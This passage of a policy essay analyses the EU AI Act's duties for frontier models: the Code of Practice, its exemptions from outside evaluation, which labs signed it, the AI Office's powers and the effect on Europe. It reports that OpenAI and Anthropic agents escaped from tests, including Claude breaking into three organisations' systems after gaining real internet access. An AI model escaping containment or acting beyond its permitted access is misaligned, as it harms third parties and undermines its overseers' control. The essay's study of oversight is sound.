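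Engineers can estimate the number of calculations used to train a model by multiplying its parameters (adjustable values) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, just above the threshold. Because this number measures computation rather than danger, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is similarly capable.

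The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. The developer must also protect the model against theft and hacking, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Following the Code gives developers a straightforward way to show that they are obeying the Act, though they may use their own methods instead. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the chapter on safety and security.

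The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, and two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so it would have had until 25 July to tell the AI Office. It is less clear whether the warning signs in May and June would have counted as a serious breach.

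Each lab still writes much of its own standard. It must set measurable tiers of risk, explain which ones it considers acceptable, and hold back any model that falls outside the acceptable tiers. But the lab decides where the tiers lie and whether a model has crossed one. The main difference from ordinary self-assessment is that the AI Office receives the lab's framework and its report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. In Illinois, by contrast, even the state will receive an auditor's report with the lab's redactions.

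### When a lab must bring in outsiders

The first draft of the Code called for independent experts to test every model with systemic risk before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators", according to The Decoder. The final text still requires outside evaluators as well as the lab's own tests, but it no longer names the AI Office as a tester, and it contains two exemptions. A lab can go without outsiders if:

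- **The model is similar to a safe one.** The new model must be no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", judged separately for each risk.
- **The lab cannot find an evaluator.** It must have searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough.

Otherwise, outsiders must test the model as part of the full risk assessment before release. The Code requires every lab to consider four risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

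As written, the Code gives evaluators generous access. Where appropriate, they should see the model's written reasoning and internal workings, and get a version with as few safeguards as possible. They should also have enough computing power and time, and information about training data and earlier tests. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, which is close to the 30-day maximum in the White House's voluntary framework. The lab may not store or analyse the tests without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

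After release, the lab must also give suitable independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the similar-model exemption applies. It cannot retaliate against them for publishing, provided they follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. That would be a stronger right to publish than METR had in its study of Anthropic's research speed, but it covers evaluations of released models, not studies of a company's internal data.

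The rules on independence are weaker. An evaluator must not depend financially on the lab and must be free to reach its own conclusions, but the Code does not ban fees or specify how much income from one client counts as dependence. The lab also chooses the evaluator, as Gujarat's factories did, although it must explain its choice to the AI Office.

### How a lab could claim an exemption

No lab appears to have publicly claimed either exemption, so an invented case has to do. Suppose a lab released Model A in February 2027 after outsiders had tested it for all four risks. In June it wants to release Model B, a cheaper version. Its staff run standard benchmarks on both, with higher scores meaning greater dangerous ability:

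| Risk | Model A | Model B | Does Model B need outside evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 61 | 60 | No |
| Cyberattacks | 48 | 57 | Yes, because it is clearly more capable |
| Manipulation | 40 | 40 | No |
| Loss of control | 33 | 33 | Yes, because people can no longer follow its written reasoning |

The last row shows that equal scores are not enough. The lab must also have no reason to think that a change in the model's design or behaviour has materially increased the risk. If the model's reasoning is unreadable, the lab has good reason to think so. For weapons and manipulation risks, the lab can go without independent evaluators if it also foresees no new way for the model to cause harm.

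The lab makes this decision itself, without prior approval, but must justify the exemption in its report to the AI Office, which is due by the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the lab is acting in good faith, the lab can submit the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable but need not justify the exemption. Model B could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the regulator learned why nobody outside the lab had tested whether it could help with weapons.

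This exemption is sensible for a minor variant, since repeating a month of tests on a nearly identical model would waste scarce evaluators' time. But small differences can add up, because the Code lets a lab disregard a minor increase in ability that does not materially increase the risk, and it does not require that outsiders ever tested the reference model. If each release were 2% more capable than the last and the lab compared it only with its immediate predecessor, the fifth release after Model A would be about 10% more capable than Model A (1.02^5 ≈ 1.10). Outsiders need not have tested any of the five for that risk. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as the reference, provided there is no good reason to think it unsafe.

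A new frontier model will usually outscore its predecessors, so its developer would more likely say that it could not find an evaluator. Few groups are qualified, and they might refuse a tight deadline or strict confidentiality terms. A lab could advertise such terms for four weeks and then truthfully report that nobody suitable had accepted. The AI Office could ask the evaluators why they refused, but by then the model would probably be on the market.

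### Who signed, and why Meta refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Microsoft and IBM signed too. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule on outside evaluators. As of January 2026, Meta was the most prominent company to have refused, and the major Chinese developers had not signed.

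Joel Kaplan, who succeeded Clegg as Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code. He argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and that its measures went far beyond the Act. He also predicted that it would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

Kaplan had a point about outside evaluators, because the clear duty to use them comes from the Code, which Meta did not sign. The Act's article on very capable models requires evaluation but does not expressly say that an outsider must do it, and its preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing". However, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of these models to have external experts test them, according to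 ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Although Meta refused to sign the Code, the Act still requires it to evaluate its models, reduce their risks, and persuade the AI Office that its methods are good enough. Meta can reasonably prefer to choose its own methods, since the science of testing changes quickly and a detailed code may become outdated. But it cannot be objecting to outside checks as such, because Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, which also includes a promise to use an external auditor. The accord gives Meta much more control over what the auditor examines than the Code does, and no regulator enforces it.

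### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model and test it, and order a developer to reduce its risks. Breaking the rules can bring a fine of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a lab with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's market access, and that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

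The power to test models is the biggest difference from Britain and the United States, where government testers depend on the labs' cooperation. The AI Office can also commission independent experts to do the testing and give them access to source code, as Lawfare notes. An evaluator that the lab neither chose nor paid could then check the work of one that the lab did choose and pay, much as the engineering colleges rechecked Gujarat's auditors. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes this testing as a further step for cases where the information from the developer is insufficient, so it is not a routine inspection.

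So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, about three weeks after its powers began. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, independent external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

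On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests, including how many incidents there had been and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Reporting deadlines cannot help in those cases, because they start only when the company finds out about an incident.

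Outside evaluators can also cause problems. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a configuration mistake at Irregular, an outside company that helped run Anthropic's tests, gave Claude real internet access. Claude then broke into the systems of three organisations.

The two companies' replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) did not report that any had opened. The AI Office has not fined anyone under these rules, and there is no public sign that it has used its power to test a model.

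Any investigation would have to settle whether the Act applies to a test inside a lab. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about this, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told the press that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

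Drawing the line there would be awkward, because a lab's duty to contain its agents would begin only after it had failed to contain them, which is too late to make it build a better sandbox. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader argument, that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's case is probably stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, than for the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI could also point out that the breach happened about three weeks before the Commission could enforce the rules, although the duties already applied.

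### Does the law hold Europe back?

The Act's duties for frontier models fall mainly on American companies, because they make most of these models. Members of the European Parliament who doubt that the EU can restrain AI make the same observation, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). The rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, so European developers do not face stricter rules in Europe than American ones.

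Most complaints about EU technology law concern overlapping rules, not independent evaluation. At a Brussels conference in June 2026, a lawyer for the software company Salesforce said that one cybersecurity incident could trigger duties under the EU's data protection law, the AI Act and a separate cybersecurity directive. An executive from Workday, another American software company, said that ASML, Siemens and Nokia were also worried about overlapping rules, according to IO+'s *Regulate to compete* (2026). The overlap is a real burden, and Clegg made a similar complaint about Europe's many data protection authorities. But the EU could cut duplicate paperwork for companies that use AI without letting OpenAI skip an outside evaluation.

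Mistral, the leading European developer, is the obvious test of whether the frontier rules burden Europe's own labs. It came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), scoring 0.33 out of 4.3. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, urged Mistral to publish a full safety framework. The index relied on public evidence up to June, before enforcement began, and Mistral did not answer its survey, so the company may do more than the score suggests. Still, there was little sign that EU law had led Mistral to spend heavily on safety.

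That could change now that the AI Office can issue fines, and the same cost is a greater burden for a small lab. The Code allows small companies to submit less detailed reports and to ask the AI Office for help finding evaluators. An American lab has another advantage because it can withhold a model from Europe and still sell it at home, while a European developer that did so would give up its home market.

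The indirect cost is more worrying. If American labs delay releasing models in the EU, European businesses that depend on those models fall behind competitors elsewhere. Earlier research found that labs had delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU, but also 7% in Britain, which has no comparable law. The gap of four percentage points is a better estimate of the effect of EU regulation than the 11%, and it may reflect data protection or competition law more than the AI Act.

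Clegg blames the Act for a fairly small part of Europe's difficulties. He told the Amsterdam audience that Europe's problem was a lack of capital and a fragmented market, and repealing the rule on outside evaluators would not fix either. In 2024, while still at Meta, he asked whether regulators could apply the Act "evenly across the world", according to IAPP. That is a reasonable test, and the frontier rules come closer to meeting it than anything in Britain or the United States, at least for companies that want to sell in Europe.

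These rules will be politically difficult to apply evenly because they fall mostly on American companies, which is also why they cost European firms so little. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and the first two labs in line for a formal investigation are both American.
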